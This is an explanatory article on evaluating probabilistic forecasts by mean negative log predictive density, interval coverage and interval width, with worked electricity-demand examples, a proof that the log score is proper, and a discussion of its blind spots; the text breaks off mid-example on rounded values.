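# Judging probabilistic forecasts by log predictive density, interval coverage and interval width

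## Forecast distributions and the three numbers that judge them

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to all the values an unknown quantity might take, whereas an ordinary forecast names a single value. Meteorologists issue probabilistic forecasts of temperature and wind, and the Bank of England has published them for inflation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, research groups sent probabilistic forecasts of cases and deaths to shared collections called forecast hubs (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, 2022).

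People who evaluate these forecasts often report three numbers. The mean negative log predictive density (NLPD) measures how much probability density the forecasts placed on the values that occurred. Interval coverage is the share of those values that fell inside the forecast intervals, which are usually meant to contain 95% of them. Interval width is the average width of those intervals.

### One forecast and one outcome

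Electricity demand is a convenient example because grid operators forecast it every day and learn the actual demand a day later. In Great Britain, the national system operator, NESO, publishes its *Day Ahead National Demand Forecast* twice a day. A companion file, *Day Ahead Half Hourly Demand Forecast Performance*, lists the forecast, the actual demand and the percentage error for each half hour since April 2021.

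A single-figure forecast doesn't indicate how large an error to expect. In *From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions*, Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron (2026) used operators' single-figure forecasts for Germany, Poland and New England to build a distribution for each hour of the following day. One shape they tried was the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, which needs only a mean and a standard deviation.

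Suppose a forecaster describes demand at 6 p.m. tomorrow by a normal distribution with mean 30 gigawatts (GW) and standard deviation 1 GW. This is a predictive distribution, which gives the probabilities a forecaster assigns to all possible values of a quantity before anyone knows it.

The height of the curve at a value is the density there. Density is probability per gigawatt, so it must be multiplied by a range of gigawatts to give a probability. At 30 GW the height is 0.399, so the chance that demand lands in a slice 0.1 GW wide around 30 is about 4%. At 31.2 GW the height is 0.194, and a slice of the same width has about half the chance. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. This happens whenever the curve is narrow enough, because the area under it must still equal 1.

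A quantile is a value with a stated probability below it. The 50% quantile of this forecast is 30 GW. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are 28.04 GW and 31.96 GW, each 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, as in any normal distribution. The range between those two is the central 95% prediction interval, which is 3.92 GW wide. "Central" means that 2.5% of the probability lies beyond each end. For a lopsided distribution, some other ranges that contain 95% of the probability are shorter, but the central one is the usual choice.

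The next evening the meters show 31.2 GW. This is the outcome.

### Why a single outcome settles so little

A single outcome inside the interval does not show that the forecast was good. The interval from a forecast with a standard deviation of 10 GW would also have contained the outcome, but that forecast would have been almost useless. An outcome of 33 GW would have fallen outside the interval without refuting the forecast, because even when the distribution is exactly correct, one outcome in twenty falls outside the 95% interval on average.

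The single-figure forecast of 30 GW has a plain error, 1.2 GW. The distribution has no such error, because it is a claim about how often things happen, and one evening has no frequency. Training slides from UCAR (2018), a consortium of American universities for atmospheric research, state flatly that nobody can verify a probabilistic forecast with one observation, and add that rare events need more data still. Slides from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, likewise treat reliability as an attribute of a forecasting system over a large set of forecasts. (There is one exception: if a forecast put zero probability on what then happened, a single outcome is enough to condemn it.)

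Even twenty forecasts are too few to measure coverage precisely. If all twenty distributions were exactly correct and the outcomes independent, there would be a 36% chance that no outcome fell outside its 95% interval, a 38% chance that exactly one did, and a 26% chance that two or more did.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes forecasting as a kind of game. On each occasion, nature picks a true distribution and draws one outcome from it, and the forecaster picks a predictive distribution. The ideal forecaster picks nature's distribution every time. Nobody sees that distribution, only the outcome, so the evaluator has to work with a list of forecast-outcome pairs, and the forecast may differ from one pair to the next.

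### Calibration and sharpness

Such a list can be judged in two ways. One is calibration, the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Bosse and colleagues explain that, for central intervals, this means the 50% intervals contain about half of the outcomes, the 90% intervals about 90%, and so on for every level. The share of outcomes that the intervals at a given level should contain is their nominal coverage, and the share they did contain is their empirical coverage. Forecasters are overconfident when their distributions are too narrow for the errors that occur, and underconfident when the distributions are too wide. Calibration can also fail through bias, when the whole distribution sits too high or too low, as Chęć and colleagues found in the grid operators' own demand forecasts.

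Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. A sharp forecast can be badly wrong (*Forecast verification*, a website that meteorologists maintain).

A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows that calibrated forecasts can differ in sharpness. Each of its 10,000 rounds drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One simulated forecaster knew μ and issued the distribution that generated the outcome. Another ignored μ and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, a normal with mean 0 and variance 2, much as a weather service might quote the historical record for the date. The first forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the second's covered 90.7%, so neither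 misstated the frequencies. But the first forecaster's intervals were narrower, with a width of 3.29 compared with 4.65, because that forecaster knew μ. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

Interval width measures sharpness, and the forecaster can compute it before the outcomes are known. Coverage and NLPD require the outcomes. NLPD responds to both calibration and sharpness.

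### The three formulas

Take *n* forecasts. For forecast *i*, let *pᵢ* be the predictive density, *Lᵢ* and *Uᵢ* the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, and *yᵢ* the outcome. Then

$$\text{NLPD} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(y_i)$$

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{L_i \le y_i \le U_i\}$$

$$\text{Mean width} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (U_i - L_i)$$

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the second formula is the number of hits divided by *n*.

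| Number | Other names | Uses outcomes? | What evaluators look for | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLPD | log score, log loss, negative log-likelihood (NLL), ignorance score, predictive deviance | Yes | Low values; negative ones are possible | Nats |
| Coverage | Empirical coverage, PICP | Yes | Close to the nominal 95%, from either side | A share |
| Mean width | MPIW, mean or average interval length | No | Small, if coverage is adequate | That of the quantity, here GW |

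*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics (2023)*, a tutorial, starts with the predictive likelihood, which is the product of the densities that a model gave to all the observed values. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and negating the sum gives the negative log-likelihood. Some papers report this total, which grows with the number of forecasts. Dividing it by *n* gives NLPD, the average in the formula above. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in density.

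The log score has confusing names and even more confusing sign conventions. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts (2011)* credits the score to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good and the name "ignorance" to Roulston and Smith, fifty years later. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation (2024)* uses that name only for the score with base-2 logarithms, measured in bits. But *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge (2024)*, which describes a contest in forecasting deaths from armed conflict, treats "log score" and "ignorance score" as synonyms. It defines the score as the log of the density, with no minus sign, yet its example scores are positive. It also gives a score of 0.014 for a probability of 1001/1011, which is correct in bits but would be 0.010 in nats.

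Bayesian statisticians commonly drop the minus sign, so higher scores are better. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models (2013)* uses this convention, as does the log predictive density score (LPDS). Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, call the LPDS the de facto standard for comparing Bayesian models. It helps to check the sign, the base of the logarithm, and whether each figure is a sum or an average before comparing two published scores.

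Coverage and width cause less trouble. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting (2019)* uses PICP for prediction interval coverage probability, although the quantity is an observed proportion, and MPIW for mean prediction interval width. It also divides MPIW by the range of the target variable so that widths can be compared across datasets. *LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series (2025)*, which forecasts consumer prices using a language model, uses "length" instead of "width" and reports it in parentheses after the coverage of each 95% interval.

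Some forecasts don't allow all three numbers to be calculated. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that set interval widths from past errors so that a chosen coverage holds on average. It can turn any single-figure forecast into an interval without specifying a distribution, so there is no density from which to calculate NLPD. *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) describes software for such intervals that reports coverage, width and a score combining them. Forecasts given as lists of quantiles have a similar problem. The European COVID-19 hub collected 23 quantiles per forecast, which don't determine the density between them, and the software of Bosse and colleagues doesn't compute a log score from forecasts in that format.

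### Five forecasts worked by hand

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each term of the NLPD has a short form. *Uncertainty Quantification Techniques for Space Weather Modeling (2022)* uses it to train neural networks that predict the density of the upper atmosphere:

$$-\ln p(y) = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma + \frac{\ln(2\pi)}{2}$$

The first term grows with the distance between the outcome and the mean, measured in standard deviations. The second term, which the paper writes in the equivalent form of half the logarithm of σ², grows with the spread of the forecast. The last term is a constant, 0.919.

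The table holds five invented forecasts of evening demand, beginning with the one above. All quantities except the last two columns are in GW.

| Day | Mean | Std. dev. | 95% interval | Width | Outcome | Inside? | −ln density (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 30.0 | 1.00 | 28.04 to 31.96 | 3.92 | 31.2 | Yes | 1.639 |
| Tue | 31.0 | 0.50 | 30.02 to 31.98 | 1.96 | 30.8 | Yes | 0.306 |
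| Wed | 29.5 | 0.25 | 29.01 to 29.99 | 0.98 | 29.6 | Yes | −0.387 |
| Thu | 32.0 | 0.50 | 31.02 to 32.98 | 1.96 | 33.3 | No | 3.606 |
| Fri | 28.0 | 2.00 | 24.08 to 31.92 | 7.84 | 29.0 | Yes | 1.737 |

On Monday the outcome was 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Half of 1.2 squared is 0.72, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and adding the constant gives 1.639. On Thursday the outcome was 1.3 GW above the mean, which is 2.6 standard deviations of that narrower forecast. Half of 2.6 squared is 3.38, the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693, and adding the constant gives 3.606. Wednesday's negative entry is not an error, because the density at the outcome was 1.47 and minus the logarithm of a number above 1 is negative.

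The rest is averaging:

- **NLPD:** (1.639 + 0.306 − 0.387 + 3.606 + 1.737) / 5 = 1.38 nats.
- **Coverage:** 4 / 5 = 80%.
- **Mean width:** (3.92 + 1.96 + 0.98 + 1.96 + 7.84) / 5 = 3.33 GW.

With five forecasts, coverage can only be a multiple of 20%, so it could not have been exactly 95%. Even if all five distributions were exactly correct, at least one outcome would fall outside its 95% interval about 23% of the time.

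If Thursday's demand had been 32.9 GW instead of 33.3 GW, with the same forecasts, it would have fallen just inside the interval. Coverage would have risen to 100%, Thursday's term would have dropped to 1.846, and the NLPD would have dropped to 1.03 nats. The mean width would have stayed at 3.33 GW because it doesn't depend on the outcomes.

Suppose instead that Thursday's outcome is 33.3 GW, as before, and that a rival forecaster issued the same five distributions except on Thursday, when the rival's had the same mean of 32 GW but a standard deviation of 1 GW. The rival's Thursday interval, 30.04 to 33.96 GW, contains the outcome, so coverage is 100%. Mean width is larger, at 3.72 GW. The rival's Thursday term is 1.764, which brings the NLPD to 1.01 nats.

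The difference of 1.84 nats between the two forecasters on Thursday means that the rival placed 6.3 times as much density on the value that occurred. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections (2026)* adds up such differences across successive observations to keep a running total of the evidence for a corrected forecast over the original. If demand had been exactly 32 GW, the rival would have scored 0.69 nats lower than the other forecaster, because its wider curve is half as high at its peak.

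## The log score and why honesty minimises it

A forecaster who reports a narrower distribution than they believe worsens their expected NLPD, even though the narrower distribution scores better on evenings when demand lands close to its mean.

Good proposed the score in *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted in 1992) to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. The paper grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in 1951. According to *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006), Good also suggested that the UK Met Office's funding should depend on its score.

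### Proper and improper scores

A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome. If lower scores are better, the rule is proper when forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. It is strictly proper when every other report has a higher expected score.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. One is to drop the logarithm and reward forecasters with their predictive density at the outcome. A forecaster who believes that demand is normal with mean 30 GW and standard deviation 1 GW then expects a reward of 0.282 for reporting this belief. Reporting a standard deviation of 0.25 GW raises the expected reward to 0.387, and narrower forecasts raise it further. Under the log score, reporting 0.25 GW instead of 1 GW raises the expected penalty from 1.42 nats to 7.53.

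Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, compared the density reward with the log score on 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each made up of five runs of a weather model. They turned each set of runs into a normal distribution centred on the average run, and multiplied the standard deviation of the runs by a common factor. The typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread of the runs, so a sensible factor had to be above 1. The density reward was highest at a factor of 0.05, which makes forecasts that were already too narrow twenty times narrower. The log score was best at a factor of 2.41.

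### The proof

Let *q* be the true density of the outcome and *p* the forecast density. The expected log score is the average of −ln *p*(*y*) over outcomes drawn from *q*:

$$S(p,q) = -\int q(y)\,\ln p(y)\,dy$$

First, split the logarithm. Since ln *p* = ln *q* − ln(*q*/*p*),

$$S(p,q) = \underbrace{-\int q(y)\ln q(y)\,dy}_{H(q)} \;+\; \underbrace{\int q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy}_{D(q\,\|\,p)}$$

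*H*(*q*) is the entropy of the true distribution, and *D*(*q*‖*p*) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the forecast.

Next, show that the divergence is never negative. The curve ln *x* lies below the line *x* − 1 everywhere except at *x* = 1, where they touch. Putting *x* = *p*/*q* wherever *q* is positive gives

$$-D(q\,\|\,p) = \int q\,\ln\frac{p}{q}\,dy \;\le\; \int_{q>0} (p-q)\,dy \;\le\; 0$$

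The last inequality holds because *q* integrates to 1 over this region and *p* to at most 1.

The divergence is zero only when *p* = *q* wherever *q* is positive (apart from isolated points, which carry no probability), and then *p* has no probability left to place elsewhere. The entropy *H*(*q*) does not depend on *p*, so if it is finite, the expected score reaches its minimum of *H*(*q*) only when *p* = *q*.

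NLPD averages over many forecasts, each with its own true distribution. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, so the result carries over, as Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, shows for proper scores in general:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NLPD}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(q_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(q_i\,\|\,p_i)$$

### What the two terms mean

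Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, explain the terms with an example in which one person sends the outcome to another, using a code that the two designed from a forecast. The most efficient code uses −log₂ *f* bits for an outcome with forecast probability *f*.

Suppose demand falls into one of four bands with true probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code designed from those probabilities uses 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits for the bands. The average is 1.75 bits, which is the entropy. A code designed from a forecast that gives every band a probability of 1/4 uses 2 bits every time. The extra 0.25 bits is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the forecast.

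Bröcker and Smith stress that the proof doesn't require a true distribution to exist. If *q* is what the forecaster believes, the forecaster expects the best score from reporting *q*, and in this sense honesty minimises the score. If *q* is the distribution that generates the outcomes, no forecast can beat it on average. But then nobody knows *q* or *H*(*q*), so an evaluator can't tell when a forecast has become perfect, as Roulston and Smith point out.

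The evaluator can compute the average entropy of the *forecasts*, which is the NLPD the forecasters would expect if their distributions were right. A mismatch with the actual NLPD suggests that the distributions are wrong, but a match is only weak evidence that the forecasts are good. In the simulation from the previous section, the forecaster who knew μ expects 1.42 nats and gets 1.42, and the one who always issued the long-run distribution expects 1.77 and gets 1.77. Both pass the check, although the second forecaster's NLPD is 0.35 nats per outcome higher because it ignores μ.

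### Only the density at the outcome counts

The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the forecast's density at the value that occurred. Two forecasts with the same density there get the same score, even if they differ elsewhere.

*Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) proves that every smooth, proper, local score for a continuous quantity is the log score, up to a positive multiple and an added function of the outcome, neither of which changes the ranking of forecasters. Bernardo was studying the design of experiments. Scientists often can't say how useful a result would be, so they may instead choose the experiment with the most expected information. Bernardo showed that this is a special case of maximising expected utility, given a reasonable constraint on the utility function.

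A short argument shows where the logarithm comes from. Let *s*(*z*) be the penalty when the density at the outcome is *z*. Suppose a forecaster who believes *q* considers moving a sliver of probability from near one value, *a*, to near another, *b*. If the score is proper, honesty is already optimal, so a tiny move in either direction must leave the expected penalty unchanged to first order. That means

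$$q(a)\,s'(q(a)) = q(b)\,s'(q(b))$$

This has to hold for every pair of values and every belief, so *z* *s*′(*z*) must be the same constant for all *z*. Only *s*(*z*) = −*k* ln *z* + constant satisfies that. The density reward fails because its derivative is constant, so *z* *s*′(*z*) changes with *z*. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, derive the same condition from a general theorem about proper scores.

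McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, credits Shuford, Albert and Massengill with an earlier version of the result for categorical outcomes, and shows that this version does not require smoothness. The result fails with two categories, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other, which makes every score local. If "local" is broadened to include the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome, other proper scores also qualify. Waghmare and Ziegel discuss one of them, the Hyvärinen score, which is useful for fitting models whose densities are known only up to a constant factor.

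### Should near misses earn credit?

Suppose demand, rounded to whole gigawatts, turns out to be 31. Two forecasters each gave 31 a probability of 20%, but the first put the remaining 80% on 30 and the second put it on 20. Both score 1.61 nats, though a grid operator who planned around 20 GW would have fallen much further short of demand than one who planned around 30 GW.

Bernardo thought that only the probability placed close to the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable, and note that atmospheric scientists have long argued for scores sensitive to distance. The CRPS is now the most common of these.

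Wheatcroft (2021), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, defends locality. Football results have a natural order, with a draw between a home win and an away win, and a popular distance-sensitive score gives credit for probability placed on a result next to the one that occurred. Wheatcroft argues that this credit does not help achieve the usual aims of scoring. In two simulation experiments, the log score outperformed both the distance-sensitive score and the Brier score, which uses squared differences between probabilities and outcomes.

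The objection matters much less over a long record. A forecaster who keeps putting 80% on 20 GW will score badly on every evening when demand is 30 GW. Smooth forecasts also get some credit for near misses, since a bell curve is still fairly high a short way from its peak. But with only a few outcomes, or when the user's losses grow with the distance between forecast and outcome, I would not expect a local score to settle which forecast was more useful.

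### The cost of a wrong spread

The normal density with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and taking minus its logarithm gives the formula from the previous section. To find the expected score, suppose the outcome really has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The average of (*y* − μ)² is then *s*² + (*m* − μ)², so

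$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln p(y)] = \ln\sigma + \frac{s^2 + (m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\ln(2\pi)}{2}$$

Roulston and Smith give this formula in bits. Now let the mean be right and write *r* = σ/*s* for the spread ratio, the forecast's standard deviation divided by the true one. Subtracting the score of the correct normal forecast, for which *r* = 1, leaves the cost of the wrong spread:

$$\text{cost}(r) = \ln r + \frac{1}{2r^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

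The table splits the increase in the log score into the change in the density curve's height and the change in the penalty for errors. The last column expresses the increase as the geometric mean of the ratio of densities at the outcome.

| Spread ratio *r* | Height: ln *r* | Errors: 1/(2*r*²) − 1/2 | Cost (nats) | Density relative to the correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.386 | 7.500 | 6.11 | 0.2% |
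| 0.5 | −0.693 | 1.500 | 0.81 | 45% |
| 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.281 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.25 | 0.223 | −0.180 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.693 | −0.375 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 4 | 1.386 | −0.469 | 0.92 | 40% |

Halving the spread raises the average log score about two and a half times as much as doubling it. The height term changes by 0.693 nats in both cases, but in opposite directions, so the larger increase from halving comes from the errors. Measured in the forecast's own standard deviations, the average squared error is 1 when the spread is right, 4 when it is halved, and 0.25 when it is doubled. The score includes half of this average, so halving the spread adds 1.5 nats through the errors, while doubling it subtracts only 0.375, and no amount of widening can reduce the error term by more than 0.5.

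A forecaster who halves the correct spread beats the honest forecast on about half of evenings, but never by more than 0.69 nats, and there is no limit to how much they can lose on the others. A short record can therefore easily make an overconfident forecaster look better than they are. A forecaster who doubles the spread can lose at most 0.69 nats to the honest forecast on any evening.

Small errors in the spread raise the expected score very little. Near *r* = 1 the increase is roughly (*r* − 1)², so a spread that is 10% too narrow adds about 0.012 nats per forecast. Scores vary so much between outcomes that this expected gap would reach two standard errors only after nearly 800 independent outcomes, compared with about 28 for a halved spread.

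A wrong mean also raises the expected NLPD, by 0.5 nats if the forecast is off by one true standard deviation and the spread is right. A forecaster who can't remove the bias can reduce this increase by widening the distribution. Roulston and Smith show that the best variance is the true variance plus the squared bias, which lowers the increase to 0.35 nats in this example. So a spread chosen to minimise NLPD may include an allowance for bias.

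The same algebra explains the factor of 2.41 in the air-pressure forecasts. If we multiply every standard deviation by the same factor, the log score is best when that factor equals the root mean square of the errors, with each error divided by its own forecast's standard deviation. This can be well above 1.55, the ratio of overall error to overall spread, because five model runs sometimes agree closely by chance, which makes an ordinary error many standard deviations wide. A few such cases can raise the factor a lot.

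### Reading a difference in nats

Exponentiating the difference between two forecasters' NLPDs gives the geometric mean of their daily density ratios. The two demand forecasters differ by 0.37 nats, so the rival placed on average e^0.37, or about 1.4, times as much density on each day's outcome. Multiplying the ratios for all five days gives Thursday's ratio of 6.3, because the two differed only on that day.

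The difference between two log scores is also the growth rate of a gambler's wealth. Suppose a bookmaker sets odds from their own probabilities, so that a winning bet on an outcome with probability *g* returns 1/*g* times the stake. A gambler spreads all their money over the outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities. If the gambler gave probability *f* to the outcome that occurs, their wealth is multiplied by *f*/*g*. The logarithm of *f*/*g* is the bookmaker's log score minus the gambler's. Roulston and Smith conclude that gamblers can expect to make money only if their expected log score is lower than the bookmaker's.

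If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker offers even odds, a gambler who knows the true probability and uses Kelly betting (after J. L. Kelly's 1956 paper) gains 0.020 nats per toss on average, or about 2% growth. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) warns that Kelly betting is risky for anyone who overestimates their edge. If the gambler believes the probability is 80%, for example, their wealth shrinks by about 8% per toss, even though they are right that heads is more likely. Hagedorn and Smith (2009) use the betting interpretation to explain weather forecasts to the public. Their scheme, Weather Roulette, expresses skill as an effective daily interest rate.

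The *total* difference in log score is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, the factor by which the outcomes should multiply the odds between two fully specified forecasting models. Gneiting and Raftery trace this to Good, who called it the weight of evidence. Someone who started with even odds between the two demand forecasters should end the week at 6.3 to 1 in favour of the rival. Even a slight advantage of 0.02 nats per outcome adds up to 10 nats over 500 outcomes, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. At such odds, one forecaster is almost certainly better than the other, but the improvement may be small and both forecasters may be poor.

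### Units, negative scores and baselines

An NLPD on its own means very little, because it depends on the unit of measurement. Changing the unit from gigawatts to megawatts divides every density by 1,000, so every log score rises by ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats. The original forecaster's NLPD goes from 1.38 to 8.29 and the rival's from 1.01 to 7.92, but the difference between them stays at 0.37.

For the same reason, a score of zero has no special meaning. A large enough unit will make the score of any continuous forecast negative, as Wednesday's was. A perfect normal forecast has a negative expected score if its standard deviation is below 0.242 in the chosen unit. The probability of a category can't exceed 1, so log scores for categorical forecasts are never negative.

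The expected score depends on how hard a quantity is to predict as well as on its unit. Suppose demand on summer nights has a true standard deviation of 0.3 GW, compared with 1 GW on winter evenings. A perfect winter forecaster has an expected score of 1.42 nats. A summer forecaster whose distributions are twice as wide as they should be has an expected score of 0.53 nats, and looks much better. The summer score is lower because of the entropy term, which no forecaster controls. Gneiting and Raftery accordingly treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

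When the outcomes differ, the usual remedy is to score a baseline on each set and report the improvement over it. A common baseline in meteorology is the climatological forecast, the historical distribution for that place and date. Many skill scores divide the improvement by what a perfect forecast would achieve, but for the log score of a continuous quantity that divisor is infinite, because a perfect forecast has infinite density at the outcome. Such ratios are also generally improper, as Gneiting and Raftery note, even when the underlying score is proper. A plain difference in nats avoids both problems, although its size still depends on how good the baseline is.

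To compare two forecasters on the same outcomes, Lindgren recommends subtracting one's score from the other's on each outcome, then estimating the uncertainty of the average difference from how much the differences vary. An evening that is hard to predict raises both scores, and subtracting removes much of that shared variation.

The outcomes also need to be new to the forecaster. In a simulation, Lindgren fitted a model to 20 observations and compared it with the model that had generated them. The fitted model scored 0.03 nats better than the true one on those 20 observations, because it had fitted their noise, but 0.21 nats worse on 2,000 new observations.

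## What the log score hides or distorts

A forecaster whose distributions are far too narrow can have the same expected NLPD as one whose distributions are far too wide. Suppose evening demand has a standard deviation of 1 GW around a mean that both forecasters know. The narrow forecaster always states a standard deviation of 0.5 GW, and the wide forecaster always states 3.55 GW. Each scores 0.81 nats worse on average than the correct forecast, by the formula for the penalty for a wrong spread. A forecaster who states the right standard deviation but a mean 1.27 GW too high does equally badly.

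| Forecaster | Stated std. dev. (GW) | Actual NLPD | NLPD the forecaster expects | Coverage of 95% intervals | Width (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 | 2.23 | 0.73 | 67% | 1.96 |
| Wide | 3.55 | 2.23 | 2.69 | almost 100% | 13.92 |
| Biased | 1 | 2.23 | 1.42 | 75% | 3.92 |

The wide forecaster's intervals are seven times as wide as the narrow forecaster's and miss about three outcomes in a trillion. A grid operator would use the two forecasts very differently, but their average log scores are the same.

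The column of expected scores, which are the entropies of the forecasters' own distributions, recovers some of the lost information. If the actual NLPD is above the expected score, the errors were larger than the distributions implied, because the distributions were too narrow or biased. If it is below, the distributions were too wide. For normal forecasts with the right mean, the gap is the error term in the cost formula, so it can't fall below −0.5. The wide forecaster's gap is already −0.46 and would barely change if the distributions were ten times wider still.

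The average also hides how much each forecaster's score varies from night to night. The narrow forecaster beats the wide one whenever demand lands within 1 GW of the mean, which happens on 68% of evenings, but loses by a lot on many of the others. Its nightly scores have a standard deviation of 2.83 nats, compared with 0.06 for the wide forecaster's.

A good NLPD doesn't show that a forecaster understands where the uncertainty comes from. Heskes (2021) and co-authors point out that predictive uncertainty has several components, and that neither the log score nor interval coverage can separate them. For example, a model might put the standard deviation of the evening-to-evening noise at 0.8 GW and that of its own estimate of the mean at 0.6 GW. These combine to 1 GW, because variances add. A model with the two figures swapped issues the same forecast and gets the same score, but more data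 could remove most of the uncertainty only in the swapped model.

### When one outcome dominates

A standard normal forecast, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, scores 1.42 nats on average if it is correct. If the outcome is 5, it scores 25/2 + 0.92 = 13.42 nats. One such outcome among 100 otherwise ordinary ones raises the NLPD by 0.12 nats, as much as making all 100 forecasts 27% too narrow.

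The log score is partly meant to penalize overconfidence about extremes. Under a standard normal distribution, an outcome at least five standard deviations from the mean has a probability of about 1 in 1.7 million. If one turns up in a set of 100, the normal shape was probably wrong, and the forecaster who chose it gave extreme outcomes too little probability.

A forecaster can guard against this by using Student's *t* distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has heavier tails. A parameter called the degrees of freedom controls how heavy they are. With five degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, it scores 7.41 nats at an outcome of 5, which is 6 nats better than the normal. If the outcomes are normal, it scores only 0.025 nats worse per forecast on average. The *t* distribution therefore has the better average score if an outcome like this happens more than about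 once in 240 forecasts.

Outliers also make comparisons less reliable. *Prediction Competitions*, a blog post about two machine-learning contests, warned that luck would play a larger part in the contest that used log loss and had test sets of 1,000 to 7,000 examples. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) note in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* that the average score converges if its expected value is finite and the test outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so the post went too far in reasoning that log loss never converges because it can be infinite. If the variance is also finite, the usual error bar on the average is two standard deviations of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number.

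But the second condition is easy to violate. A normal forecast's score grows with the square of the error, so the variance of the score depends on the fourth power of the error. If the outcomes follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, the score has a finite mean but infinite variance. An evaluator can still compute an error bar from the sample, but it may be misleadingly small until the next extreme outcome.

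### Air pressure and the wrong tails

The 16,015 normal forecasts of air pressure from the previous section had the wrong tails, so when Gneiting and Raftery looked for the best factor by which to widen them, they got a different factor under each criterion they tried.

| Criterion | Best factor |
|---|---|
| Log score | 2.41 |
| Quadratic score | 2.18 |
| 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes | 2.11 |
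| Spherical score | 1.84 |
| 50% intervals cover 50% of outcomes | 1.78 |
| CRPS | 1.62 |

The quadratic and spherical scores are also strictly proper and computed from the density. The CRPS, which compares the cumulative forecast distribution with the outcome, is strictly proper here too. If one of the candidate factors had given the correct distributions, it would have scored best on all four scores, apart from sampling noise. Different factors score best because none gave the correct distributions, and proper scores can rank wrong forecasts differently.

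In the two coverage rows, the 50% intervals needed widening by a factor of 1.78 and the 90% intervals by 2.11, so the normal curve fell off too quickly away from its centre. A single factor has to widen the whole curve to widen the tails, and widening it improved the log score because of the records in which the five runs nearly coincided.

Even a perfect set of model runs would have the same problem. Suppose the five runs and the outcome are independent draws from one normal distribution. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the error divided by their standard deviation follows Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, apart from a constant multiplier. For a normal forecast, the factor with the best log score would then be 1.41 times the ratio of overall error to overall spread. In the pressure data that ratio was 1.55 and the best factor was 2.41, which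 is 1.56 times as large, so chance agreement among so few runs could account for much of the difference.

Coverage rises with the factor, so both the 50% and the 90% intervals contained too many outcomes at 2.41 and too few at 1.62. A forecaster who tuned the spread by log score would have been underconfident about ordinary days to limit the penalty on rare ones. A heavier-tailed distribution would reduce the need for that compromise.

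Folie and Hutchinson (2022), in *Multivariate Prediction Intervals for Random Forests*, had the same difficulty with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They measured spread by the disagreement among the trees and multiplied it by a factor estimated from past errors. The factor needed for correct coverage rose sharply at coverage levels above about 90%. Choosing the factor by likelihood, which amounts to minimising NLPD, gave a larger value than matching coverage at 68%. They chose to match coverage at 68% to reduce the influence of outliers.

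### Spikes on rounded values

Suppose the grid operator publishes demand to the nearest 0.1 GW. A forecaster uses the correct normal distribution to calculate the probability of each value that could be published, then concentrates that probability in an interval 0.001 GW wide, centred on the value.

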